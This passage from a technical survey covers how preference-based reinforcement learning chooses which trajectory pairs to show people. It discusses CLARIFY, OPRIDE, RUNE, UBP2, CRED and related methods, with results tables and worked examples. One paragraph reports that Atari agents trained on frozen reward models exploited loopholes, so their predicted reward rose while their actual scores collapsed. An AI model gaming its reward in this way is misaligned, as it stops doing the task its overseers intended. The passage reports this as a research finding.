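These results look less favourable for entropy and disagreement than those in *B-Pref*, perhaps partly because the teachers differed. Zhou and Biyik drew their simulated answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, so answers on close pairs were nearly coin flips. This is closer to how people answer than a script that never makes mistakes, but it also favours information gain, which assumes that answers follow exactly this formula. When they used answers from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, since their method assumes that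 all the answers reflect one person's preferences.

### Learning which pairs people can tell apart

All the rules so far use the reward models to infer whether a person will be able to answer. *CLARIFY* instead learns this from the person's own record of answers and refusals. Mu and colleagues designed it for offline learning, in which the algorithm has a fixed collection of trajectories and can't produce new ones. CLARIFY learns an embedding that maps segments to points, which are far apart if the person could distinguish the segments and close together if not.

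An encoder network turns each segment into 16 numbers, the coordinates of its point. A second network, the decoder, has to reconstruct the actions in the segment from these numbers and the states, which keeps the embedding tied to what the robot did. Two further losses shape the distances. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the points for the two segments in a query and $\ell$ the ordinary distance between them. The ambiguity loss is

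$$L_{\text{amb}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\big[\ell(z_0,z_1)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\big[\ell(z_0,z_1)\big].$$

On its own, this loss tends to overfit when there are few answers, and it can collapse the ambiguous segments onto a single point. It also does not depend on which segment won.

The quadrilateral loss uses this missing information. It takes two answered queries at a time. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the points for the winner and loser of the first, and $u_2$ and $v_2$ those for the second:

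$$L_{\text{quad}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(u_1,u_2)+\ell(v_1,v_2)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(u_1,v_2)+\ell(u_2,v_1)\big].$$

This loss pulls winners together and losers together, and pushes winners away from the losers of other queries. Since it works on pairs of queries, 50 answers give 1,225 training examples, which reduces the overfitting. The grouping is right only on average, though. A walker that beats a fallen robot may be worse than a walker that loses to a sprinter, but the loss still groups the first walker with the winners. A third, smaller term keeps the points near the origin.

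CLARIFY sorts past queries into bins by the distance between their two trajectories and estimates the share in each bin that the person could answer, $\rho_{\text{clr}}$, and the share they could not, $\rho_{\text{amb}}=1-\rho_{\text{clr}}$. It then gives each bin two weights, one proportional to $\max(0,\rho_{\text{clr}}-\rho_{\text{amb}})$ and the other to $\rho_{\text{clr}}/\rho_{\text{amb}}$, scales each set of weights to add up to 1 across bins, and averages the two. New queries are chosen by rejection sampling, where the average weight for a candidate pair's distance sets the chance of keeping it.

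Suppose there are two bins, and the person could answer 40% of the queries in the near bin and 80% in the far bin. The first weight is 0 for the near bin and 1 for the far bin, and the second is 0.14 and 0.86. The averages are 0.07 and 0.93, so a far pair is about 13 times as likely to be kept as a near one. CLARIFY then selects the pairs with the greatest ensemble disagreement from those it kept.

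This last step matters because choosing pairs for clarity alone works poorly. When Mu and colleagues chose only pairs at the distances most likely to be clear, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on a dial-turning task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on a task of sweeping an object into a target area. They suggest the chosen queries were too similar to one another. Many of the answers, though easy to give, were probably also predictable in advance and therefore uninformative.

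### How well CLARIFY works

The main experiments use a scripted teacher that skips a query if the two segments' returns differ by less than $\varepsilon H r_{\text{avg}}$, where $H=50$ is the segment length and $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average true reward per step in the dataset. Mu and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ the skip rate, although it sets the threshold for skipping rather than the share of queries skipped. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the teacher skips any pair whose returns differ by less than half the return of an average segment.

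Selecting queries by disagreement gave this teacher more ambiguous pairs than using a plain reward model without such selection. OPRL, an offline method, selects by disagreement, and on four tasks the teacher could answer only 13% to 32% of its queries, compared with 36% to 50% for the plain reward model and 47% to 76% for CLARIFY. But OPRL still trained better policies than the plain reward model on all nine tasks in the main comparison, which suggests that a few informative answers can help more than many routine ones.

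The table compares CLARIFY with the best of five other methods on each task. Depending on the task, the best is OPRL, LiRE, which builds ranked lists of segments, or Preference Transformer, which uses a larger kind of network for the reward. The first seven rows give success rates in per cent, and the last two give returns.

| Task | Trained on true reward | CLARIFY, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Best other, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | CLARIFY, $\varepsilon=0.7$ | Best other, $\varepsilon=0.7$ |
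|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 94.9 | 29.4 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Turn a dial | 76.5 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Open a drawer | 98.6 | 83.5 | 72.7 | 78.6 | 64.7 |
| Pull a handle sideways | 99.3 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| Hammer a nail | 72.0 | 26.8 | 16.2 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Insert a peg | 88.4 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Sweep into a target | 79.4 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
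| Cheetah, run | 607 | 617 | 554 | 593 | 515 |
| Walker, walk | 830 | 796 | 789 | 817 | 795 |

CLARIFY has the highest average in every comparison except peg insertion at $\varepsilon=0.7$, where OPRL and LiRE are slightly ahead. Several of its leads, including those on peg insertion and the walker at $\varepsilon=0.5$, are too small to mean much with six runs per method. On the box, hammer and peg tasks, it still scores far below a policy trained on the true reward, so clear queries don't solve the hard tasks.

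Two features of the set-up favour CLARIFY. LiRE normally records close pairs as ties and learns from them, but Mu and colleagues left those pairs out of its training. They also used better trajectories than those in the original dataset for some tasks, because every method might otherwise have failed with the skipping teacher. Their separate comparison across query budgets is hard to interpret. Its scores for the plain reward model at 1,000 queries are identical to those for OPRL in the main results, so a column may be mislabelled.

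The test with people is small but closer to the problem the method is meant to solve. On the walker task, over three runs of 100 queries each, the labellers answered 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and 87% of those answers matched the hidden reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%, as reported earlier. CLARIFY therefore got about 55 correct answers per hundred queries, compared with 36 for OPRL, and its return was 421, compared with 266. The labellers were again the paper's own authors, and CLARIFY's return is still only about half of what the true reward gives.

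CLARIFY can't apply its rule to the first queries, because it needs answers and skips to learn which pairs are clear. It begins with a random batch that isn't screened for ambiguity, with 50 queries in the scripted experiments and 20 in the human one. The batch of 50 uses 5% of the 1,000-query budget on the robot-arm tasks, but 25% of the 200-query budget on the walker. A fixed dataset helps because it can already contain good behaviour. If the first batch came from a random policy, nearly every query might be ambiguous, and the encoder would have almost no clear pairs to learn from.

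### Queries that change the policy

A reward model can be wrong about things that don't affect the policy. Suppose it is unclear whether the far corner of the table deserves a reward of −3 or −5 per step. The arm should stay out of the corner in either case, so an answer that settles the question improves the reward model and leaves the policy as it was. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward $r$, then $r$ determines $\pi^*$, and any answer $y$ satisfies

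$$I(\pi^*;y)\le I(r;y).$$

An answer can't provide more information about the best policy than about the reward, and it may provide much less.

Hu and colleagues described this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They argued that the usual rules select pairs from all past experience to improve the reward model overall, even on behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. They proposed taking queries from the policy's most recent trajectories instead, so that the reward model becomes accurate where it will next be used to train the policy. This seems right once the policy is moderately competent, but at the very start of training the most recent trajectories are random twitching, which people find hardest to compare.

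The PreferenceEKF results hint at the same gap between reward quality and policy quality. Zhou and Biyik trained policies with the reward models from all five methods, and the policies performed about equally well even though some reward models were better than others. The D4RL test may have been too easy. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL because offline reinforcement learning can do well on it even with wrong rewards.

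Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, put the policy into the selection rule itself. Like CLARIFY, OPRIDE works with a fixed dataset. It fits several reward models to random resamples of the answers, and then uses offline reinforcement learning to train a value function for each. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state if the agent acts well from there on. The rule picks the two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and the two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, that maximise

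$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

Suppose $V_i$ gives the two trajectories values of 10 and 4, while $V_j$ gives them 5 and 9. The score is $|5-(-5)|=10$, and the answer will count against one of the two functions. If $V_j$ instead gives 5 and −1, the functions differ by 5 on both trajectories but agree that the first is better by 6. The score is zero, which is correct because a comparison can't reveal a difference that is the same for both trajectories.

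With only ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks. OPRL averaged 30.4, and an earlier method that also selects queries for their relevance to the policy averaged 57.0. OPRIDE's lead over that earlier method was smaller on six maze tasks, 56.8 to 52.8. OPRIDE did not lead on every task; on lever pulling, for example, OPRL scored 63.2 and OPRIDE scored 51.8.

OPRIDE also discounts future rewards more heavily where the value functions disagree, so the overall scores don't isolate the effect of the selection rule. To isolate it, Yang and colleagues kept the discounting and changed only how queries were chosen. The average score over seven tasks was 58.1 when queries were random, 56.8 when they were chosen by disagreement and 83.5 when they were chosen by the value rule. More than half of the gain over random queries came from two tasks, inserting a peg (13.8 to 79.0)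 and sweeping (28.7 to 78.5). The other five improved from 72.8 to 85.4 on average.

Some of these tasks hardly test the queries, because offline training scores almost as well with a wrong reward. When Yang and colleagues gave every step a reward of zero, offline training still scored 57.5 on a pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. On the soccer task, training on the negative of the true reward scored 44.0, compared with OPRIDE's 45.4. But on sweeping, zero reward scored only 29.0, so OPRIDE's 78.5 is evidence that the queries helped.

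Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The part due to limited feedback shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ queries, so halving it takes about four times as many queries. The proof applies to a procedure that picks two promising policies and samples a new trajectory from each, whereas the version used in the experiments picks from stored trajectories.

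The value rule doesn't measure whether a person could answer the query. Two trajectories may look nearly the same in the clip but have very different consequences later. It would be natural to combine the rule with a filter like CLARIFY's, although ten queries would give the filter very little to learn from.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Another way to narrow down the questions is to work out what earlier teaching failed to cover. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider robots that start with a few demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. They keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people, and there is an apple on the table that doesn't matter. The reward is a weighted sum of measurable features,

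$$R_w(\xi)=\sum_l w_l\,\phi_l(\xi),$$

where $\phi_l(\xi)$ is the total of feature $l$ along trajectory $\xi$, such as distance to the laptop, and $w_l$ is its unknown weight.

The usual approach is to estimate the weights from the demonstrations and then choose queries by information gain. But the demonstrations can be misleading about features the person neglected. If the person happened to bring the mug close to somebody several times, the robot may infer that closeness is good, and its first queries then go toward correcting this mistake.

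Merker and colleagues correct the starting estimate before asking any questions. They sort the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones, using an earlier method based on how the features vary in the demonstrations and a language model prompted to assess relevance from the task description. They keep the estimate for the laptop, replace the one for distance to people with a flat distribution that treats all weights as equally plausible, and concentrate the one for the apple near zero. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected feature, so the ordinary information gain formula selects trajectories that differ in their distance to people.

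The robot also tells the person what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that when they compare trajectories, which can make an ambiguous query easier to answer. For example, if one trajectory is safer for the laptop and the other is safer for a bystander, the person may find it hard to say which is better overall but can easily say which stays farther from the bystander.

In simulations with a robot arm in two cluttered scenes, the corrected starting estimate outperformed standard active learning when there were few queries. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with human users, the corrected estimate and the explanations each brought the learned reward significantly closer to what people wanted, and using both worked better than using either alone.

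Unlike a neural reward model, the method needs a list of the relevant features in advance. It also depends on the robot sorting them correctly. If the robot wrongly classifies distance to people as irrelevant, the starting estimate gives that feature a weight near zero and the explanation directs the person's attention elsewhere, so the queries are unlikely to uncover the error. Even when the sorting is correct, focusing on one feature makes it harder to learn how features trade off, because Merker and colleagues model such answers as depending on that feature alone. The answers then show clearly that the mug should stay farther from people, but how much a bystander's safety should count against the laptop's can be inferred only indirectly, from how consistently the person chooses.

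## How can exploration supply behaviour that people can compare?

A selection rule can only choose among segments that the agent has already recorded, so the agent first has to produce behaviour worth asking people about. If the robot arm has only twitched above the table, even the highest-scoring query is a bad one.

### Exploring before the first question

The PEBBLE algorithm of Lee and colleagues trains the policy for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a query. The reward in this period is intrinsic, meaning that the program computes it from the agent's own experience without reference to the task. Then the usual loop starts, with three reward models and the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. The experience from the first 10,000 steps stays in the replay buffer.

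The intrinsic reward is meant to raise the state entropy,

$$\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E\big[\log p(s)\big],$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state $s$. Entropy is low when the agent keeps returning to a few states and high when its visits spread out evenly. Nobody can write down $p(s)$ for a state with dozens of coordinates, but the distances between stored states give an estimate. Let $d$ be the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $N$ stored states. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ then contains about $k$ of them, and its volume is $c\,d^{\,q}$ for a state with $q$ coordinates and some constant $c$. The density is therefore about $k/(N c\,d^{\,q})$, and

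$$-\log p(s)\approx q\log d+\log\frac{Nc}{k}.$$

The second term is the same for every state, and $q$ only changes the scale. Dropping both leaves the intrinsic reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s_k\rVert,$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$.

Suppose the hand moves along a line, the buffer holds the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 cm, and $k=2$. The second-nearest neighbour of the position at 1 cm is 1 cm away, so the reward there is $\log 1=0$. The second-nearest neighbour of the position at 20 cm is 18 cm away, so the reward there is $\log 18\approx 2.9$. The policy learns to move the hand to 20 cm. Once the hand has also visited 19 and 21 cm, the second-nearest neighbour of 20 cm is 1 cm away and the reward there drops to zero, so the policy has to move the hand to other positions to get reward.

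Lee and colleagues tested what pre-training contributes by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per version. The first version had neither pre-training nor relabelling (updating old rewards), the second added relabelling, and the third also added pre-training. The third version learned faster and reached a higher final return than the second. The researchers attribute this gain to the teacher seeing more diverse behaviour, and report the results as learning curves rather than numbers.

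The experiment can't establish that explanation. Pre-training also fills the buffer with varied experience and gives the policy some practice at moving, and either could help even if the teacher's answers were no better. On the four-legged robot and the walker, pre-training improved even an on-policy method, which discards old experience. The stored data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the policy's earlier practice still could. A cleaner test would give both versions the same initial policy and buffer and vary only the segments shown to the teacher. It would also need human teachers instead of a scripted one.

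PEBBLE did use human feedback on a small scale, teaching a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 queries, whereas the 2017 system had needed 900. Much else changed between the two systems, so pre-training can't explain the whole reduction.

### Different but not better or worse

State entropy rewards any kind of variety, including kinds that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose that pressing the button changes the state by a distance of 0.05, while carrying the hand to an empty corner changes it by 0.5. If neither state has closer neighbours in the buffer, the agent earns $\log 10\approx 2.3$ more intrinsic reward for reaching the corner than for pressing the button. The agent may then fill its buffer with visits to corners. A person who sees the hand in the left corner in one clip and in the right corner in the other can easily tell the clips apart but has no reason to prefer either.

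The measure also depends on units. If joint speeds in the state run into the tens while positions are fractions of a metre, the speeds dominate the distance, and thrashing about counts as exploration.

How much exploration matters probably depends on the task. A walker that tries many postures will sometimes be upright, which people can recognise as better than lying down. A robot arm given 10,000 steps may never touch a small button, or may touch it in so few segments that a random query doesn't include them.

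### Starting from demonstrations

A person who can do the task can demonstrate it to lead the agent directly to the states that matter. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

1. An expert plays the game, and the program trains the policy to imitate the recorded moves.
2. The imitating policy plays, and the first queries use clips from its games.
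3. The program fits a reward model to the answers and continues with the usual loop, keeping the expert's moves in the replay buffer throughout.

They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 answers, most of them from a program with access to the score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore a lot before scoring, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 answers outperformed one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a clear improvement. In most of the other games demonstrations made little difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance, apparently because the expert played rather badly.

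Demonstrations can also supply answers without an annotator. In one version, Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the first queries with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the winner. This added two answers for every one that the annotator gave, and it improved results in the three games that were hardest to explore. It made results worse in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, so the automatic answers favoured mediocre play.

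Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, while a judge only has to recognise it done well. Nobody could have steered the one-legged robot through a backflip. The method also needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, as *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out, so a video of a person pressing a button would not be enough. Where demonstrations are available, they seem well worth having. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that they typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

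Trying to guide exploration by favouring clips in which the agent heads somewhere promising can backfire. When contractors in the Atari experiments did this, the reward model learned to assign high reward to the approach itself, and the agent got stuck repeating it.

### Practising distinct skills

In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues criticise state entropy for a different reason: it rewards coverage without requiring distinct behaviours. If a table has four regions and a policy spends a quarter of every trajectory in each, the state entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four regions, but all the trajectories are alike. Four policies that each stay in a different region also give 2 bits when their states are pooled, and their trajectories are easy to tell apart.

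S-EPOA therefore gives the policy an extra input $z$, a list of ten numbers called a skill, and trains it so that different skills lead to different states. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information between state and skill,

$$I(s;z)=\mathcal H(s)-\mathcal H(s\mid z),$$

which is 0 bits for the single roaming policy and 2 bits for the four specialists. The corresponding intrinsic reward is

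$$r^{\text{int}}=\log q(s\mid z)-\log p(s),$$

where $q(s\mid z)$ is a learned estimate of how often skill $z$ visits state $s$. If the agent spends 20% of its time in some region overall but 60% under skill $z$, that skill earns $\log 3\approx 1.1$ for being there. In a region where it spends only 5% of its time, it earns $\log 0.25\approx -1.4$.

When questioning starts, a further network $\hat R(z)$ estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model. The program scores a pair of segments from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

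$$\big(1+|\hat R(z_0)-\hat R(z_1)|\big)\big(1+\text{disagreement}\big),$$

after scaling the gap and the disagreement to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with a gap of 0.8 and disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.7, ahead of a pair with a gap of 0.1 and the maximum disagreement, which scores 2.2. The first factor offsets a tendency of the second. If the reward models' errors are equally large for every segment, their predicted probabilities vary most when the two returns are close, so disagreement alone leans towards pairs that are hard to judge. To choose its own behaviour, the agent samples 50 skills and uses the one with the highest estimated return.

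The noisy teacher described earlier guesses when two trajectories have similar returns. It could tell the trajectories apart in more of S-EPOA's queries than in queries chosen by disagreement.

| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, run | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, run | 25% | 29% |

The gain is large for the cheetah and the walker but slight for the four-legged robot, and even at best the teacher guesses on half of the queries. The test also suits S-EPOA, which looks for skills whose whole trajectories differ in return, because this teacher judges by that same difference. People see only short clips, although labellers in a small test also found S-EPOA's queries easier.

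Most of S-EPOA's agents ended up with higher returns than agents trained with rival methods. When Mu and colleagues removed one component at a time on the running four-legged robot, skill pre-training greatly increased returns under either selection rule, and the new rule increased them further. But the version without skill pre-training had no pre-training at all, and S-EPOA's agents pre-train for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps, compared with 9,000 in their version of PEBBLE. At the speed of the clips, a million steps is over eight hours of movement and 9,000 steps is less than five minutes. Eight hours of movement is much harder to collect on a real robot than in a simulator. An agent that maximised state entropy for equally long might have closed some of the gap, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

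S-EPOA also trains its reward model on shortened copies of answered pairs and on unanswered pairs for which the model's own prediction is very confident. Without this data augmentation, S-EPOA did about as poorly as its rivals. The fairest comparison is probably with SURF, a version of PEBBLE that uses the same augmentation. S-EPOA averaged 444 and SURF 404 with 500 queries, and 507 and 488 with 2,000. S-EPOA was ahead at every budget tested, but the runs varied too much for any of these leads to be decisive.

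### A bonus for disagreement

Pre-training ends before anyone has said what they want, so it can't use the answers. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring during questioning and direct it towards behaviour that the answers haven't settled. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus for disagreement to the learned reward,

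$$r_t=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that the ensemble predicts. Ensemble disagreement as a selection rule picks questions from stored behaviour, while RUNE uses it to decide what the agent does next.

Suppose three reward models give an action 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.36, so with $\beta_0=0.05$ the total is about 0.418. If all three models give another action 0.41, its total is 0.41. The bonus makes the first action score higher, but only because the means were close. Since RUNE limits predicted rewards to between −1 and 1, the bonus can never be much more than 0.05 per step. It also halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps, depending on the setting of $\rho$.

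Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks and to an on-policy method on button pressing, using a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. RUNE matched or improved the average final success rate in every comparison. The rate rose from 35% to 51% in button pressing with 10,000 queries, and from 80% to 100% in door closing with 500 queries.

These gains are uncertain because each method was run only five times. The 80% for door closing has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four successful runs and one complete failure would give, so the improvement may depend on a single run. The same is true of sweeping with 10,000 queries. The consistency of the gains across tasks is better evidence than any one result.

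RUNE also learned faster than versions of PEBBLE with other exploration bonuses, including one for state entropy, although those bonuses also helped. This supports letting the answers direct exploration. On a door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true one than PEBBLE's. But Liang and colleagues measured closeness on states visited by a random policy, which rarely reaches the door handle. The measurement is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the learned reward is in the states where it matters most.

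### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

RUNE's policy learns about a disputed state only after it has stumbled on it. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the agent look ahead. Their agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to imagine trajectories before acting. For a plan of $H$ steps, it maximises the expected value of

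$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the mean predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the mean estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ are the uncertainties of the reward, dynamics and value models, and the program adjusts their weights $\lambda$ during training. At each step the planner samples 512 action sequences of 7 or 11 steps, refines the best 64 over six rounds, carries out the first action and plans again. When the query budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

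UBP2 also has its own rule for choosing queries, which scores a pair by the mean predicted probability that the first segment wins plus the spread of the predictions. This is an odd way to seek information gain. A pair on which every model predicts 0.99 scores 0.99, while a pair on which half predict 0.95 and half 0.05 scores 0.95, although a person's answer about the second pair would give the models much more information. But the rule favours pairs with a clear expected winner, which a person might find easier to judge.

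Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with 5 to 15 runs per task and simulated answers. The table gives success rates averaged across a million training steps, so a method scores higher if it learns sooner.

| Task | Query budget | UBP2 | Same planner, no uncertainty terms | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| Close a window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 |
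| Press a handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 |
| Press a coffee machine's button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 |
| Open a tap | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 |
| Sweep into a target | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 |
| Hammer a nail | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

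Planning alone improved little on RUNE on average, so most of UBP2's lead comes from its uncertainty terms and query rule, both of which the plain planner lacks. But when the agent learned from camera images, UBP2 did no better than the plain planner on a walking task and did worse than a method without planning on the cheetah task.

Removing one part at a time shows that uncertainty about the reward contributed surprisingly little.

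| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without the reward term $\sigma^r$ | 75.5 |
| Without the value term $\sigma^q$ | 74.3 |
| Without the dynamics term $\sigma^d$ | 69.8 |
| Without the query rule | 69.3 |
| Without the reward and value terms | 70.8 |

The value estimates are built from the predicted rewards, so $\sigma^q$ already contains much of the uncertainty about the reward. That may be why removing $\sigma^r$ lowers performance by 0.6 points when $\sigma^q$ is present and by 3.5 points when it is absent. The dynamics term is also informative before anyone has answered a question, because it depends on where the arm has been, whereas the first disagreements between reward models mostly reflect their random initial weights.

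### When disagreement is worth pursuing

A bonus for disagreement between reward models works well when the behaviour they disagree about matters to the task and a person is still answering queries. Suppose one model rewards touching the button and another doesn't. The bonus draws the arm to the button, so the buffer fills with segments that show contact, and a person can easily judge these better than segments without it. If the behaviour turns out to be worthless, such as waving an open gripper, exploring it uses a few queries but corrects the model that rewarded it.

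An agent that looks for errors in the reward model should do so while people can still correct them. Ibarz and colleagues took finished reward models from successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them without asking people any more questions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed. When questioning continued during training, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common, and the problem didn't persist. UBP2 meets this condition by ending its planning with the last query. RUNE's bonus fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the answers have resolved any uncertainty.

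Errors that all the reward models share are harder to handle. If all three give an open gripper a reward of 0.8, the spread is zero, so there is no bonus to flag the error, and the mean is high, so the agent pursues it as ordinary reward. RUNE's models are prone to this because they have the same design and learn from the same answers. Nabail and colleagues prove that UBP2's average shortfall per episode shrinks as training goes on, assuming that the models' errors stay within a known multiple of their stated uncertainty. They acknowledge that ensembles of neural networks may not meet this condition.

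Some disagreement also persists because nobody can answer the queries that would remove it. If the reward models disagree about two fallen robots, as in the earlier example, the bonus encourages the robot to keep falling over. A person would probably skip the query, which leaves the disagreement and the bonus in place. This problem did not arise in the published tests of RUNE and UBP2, which used scripted teachers.

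## Can trajectories be constructed for the purpose of a comparison?

However well an agent explores, its questions still depend on what the policy happened to do. An algorithm can instead decide what a person should compare and construct trajectories that show it. It can search for these trajectories with an optimiser, which may also change the robot's surroundings, or have a language model write them. Unlike recorded behaviour, a constructed trajectory may be physically impossible or worse than the algorithm assumes.

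### Searching for a pair with an optimiser

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues already constructed their queries in 2017, in the work that introduced volume removal. They taught a simulated car how to drive, using a reward that was a weighted sum of features such as its speed. The unknowns in their search were the two sequences of actions, $a^1$ and $a^2$:

$$\max_{a^1,\,a^2}\ \min(\bar p,\;1-\bar p)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

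As before, $\bar p$ is the average probability, over the candidate reward functions, that the person prefers the first trajectory, and $f$ is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. The constraint ensures that the car could drive both trajectories. Because $f$ was a known formula, the optimiser could calculate how a slightly sharper turn would change the features, and through them $\bar p$, and adjust both trajectories accordingly. In the driving tests, the algorithm learned the reward faster than versions that asked random questions or didn't construct their own.

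Information gain avoids volume removal's preference for identical trajectories, but Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *CRED* that searching directly for the pair with the highest information gain often gets stuck at one that is only better than its close neighbours. This can happen in the button task because, when the hand misses the button, a slightly different path misses it too, so small adjustments don't reveal that a press would make a much better question. The dynamics are also harder to write down for an arm pushing against a spring than for a car on a flat road.

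### Hypothetical behaviour from a learned model

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) dealt with the missing formula in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, learns a dynamics model from recorded experience, along with a model of the states in which an attempt can begin. It then searches for an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

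Here $J(\tau)$ estimates how useful it would be to ask about the trajectory, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned models, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. Suppose one trajectory has a usefulness of 5 and a log-probability of −40, and another has 3 and −10. With $\lambda=0.01$ the totals are 4.6 and 2.9, so the search picks the first. With $\lambda=0.1$ they are 1 and 2, so it picks the second, more realistic trajectory.

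ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The first favours trajectories on which the reward models disagree, and the second favours trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled. The third favours the highest predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model overrates. The fourth favours the lowest predicted reward, so the person can correct the model's predictions about disastrous behaviour without the robot carrying it out.

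In ReQueST, the person labels the imagined behaviour with rewards instead of comparing two trajectories, so it doesn't strictly learn from preferences, but the same search could supply pairs to compare. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game that the agent sees as images. Its reward models carried over to new starting conditions better than those of earlier methods.

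A learned dynamics model needs useful experience, so this approach doesn't fully avoid the problem of early training. If the arm has only twitched above the table, the model has no data on what happens when the button is pressed. A large $\lambda$ then keeps the imagined behaviour close to twitching, while a small $\lambda$ allows imagined button presses that are largely guesswork.

### Choosing the setting as well

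CRED, by Tung and colleagues, also lets the algorithm choose the environment. Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a table, and two rewards are equally plausible. One subtracts 1 for every point of the path above electronics, and the other subtracts 1 for every point above fruit. If the laptop and the apple are both out of the way, the best path is the same straight line under either reward, so there is nothing to compare. The algorithm can instead arrange the table so that the robot has to pass over one or the other, with three points of the path above that object. The path over the apple then scores 3 higher under the first reward, and the path over the laptop scores 3 higher under the second. As tabulated earlier, an answer now provides 0.72 bits of information.

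Like the driving work, CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after every answer. For a given setting, it constructs a pair as follows.

1. It draws many sets of weights from the current distribution and keeps a smaller number that point in very different directions.
2. For each set it keeps, it finds the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones. Tung and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning.
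3. It computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.

The second step does a lot to prevent ambiguity. Each trajectory is a competent attempt at something, even if the person doesn't want it, so the person never has to judge random twitching.

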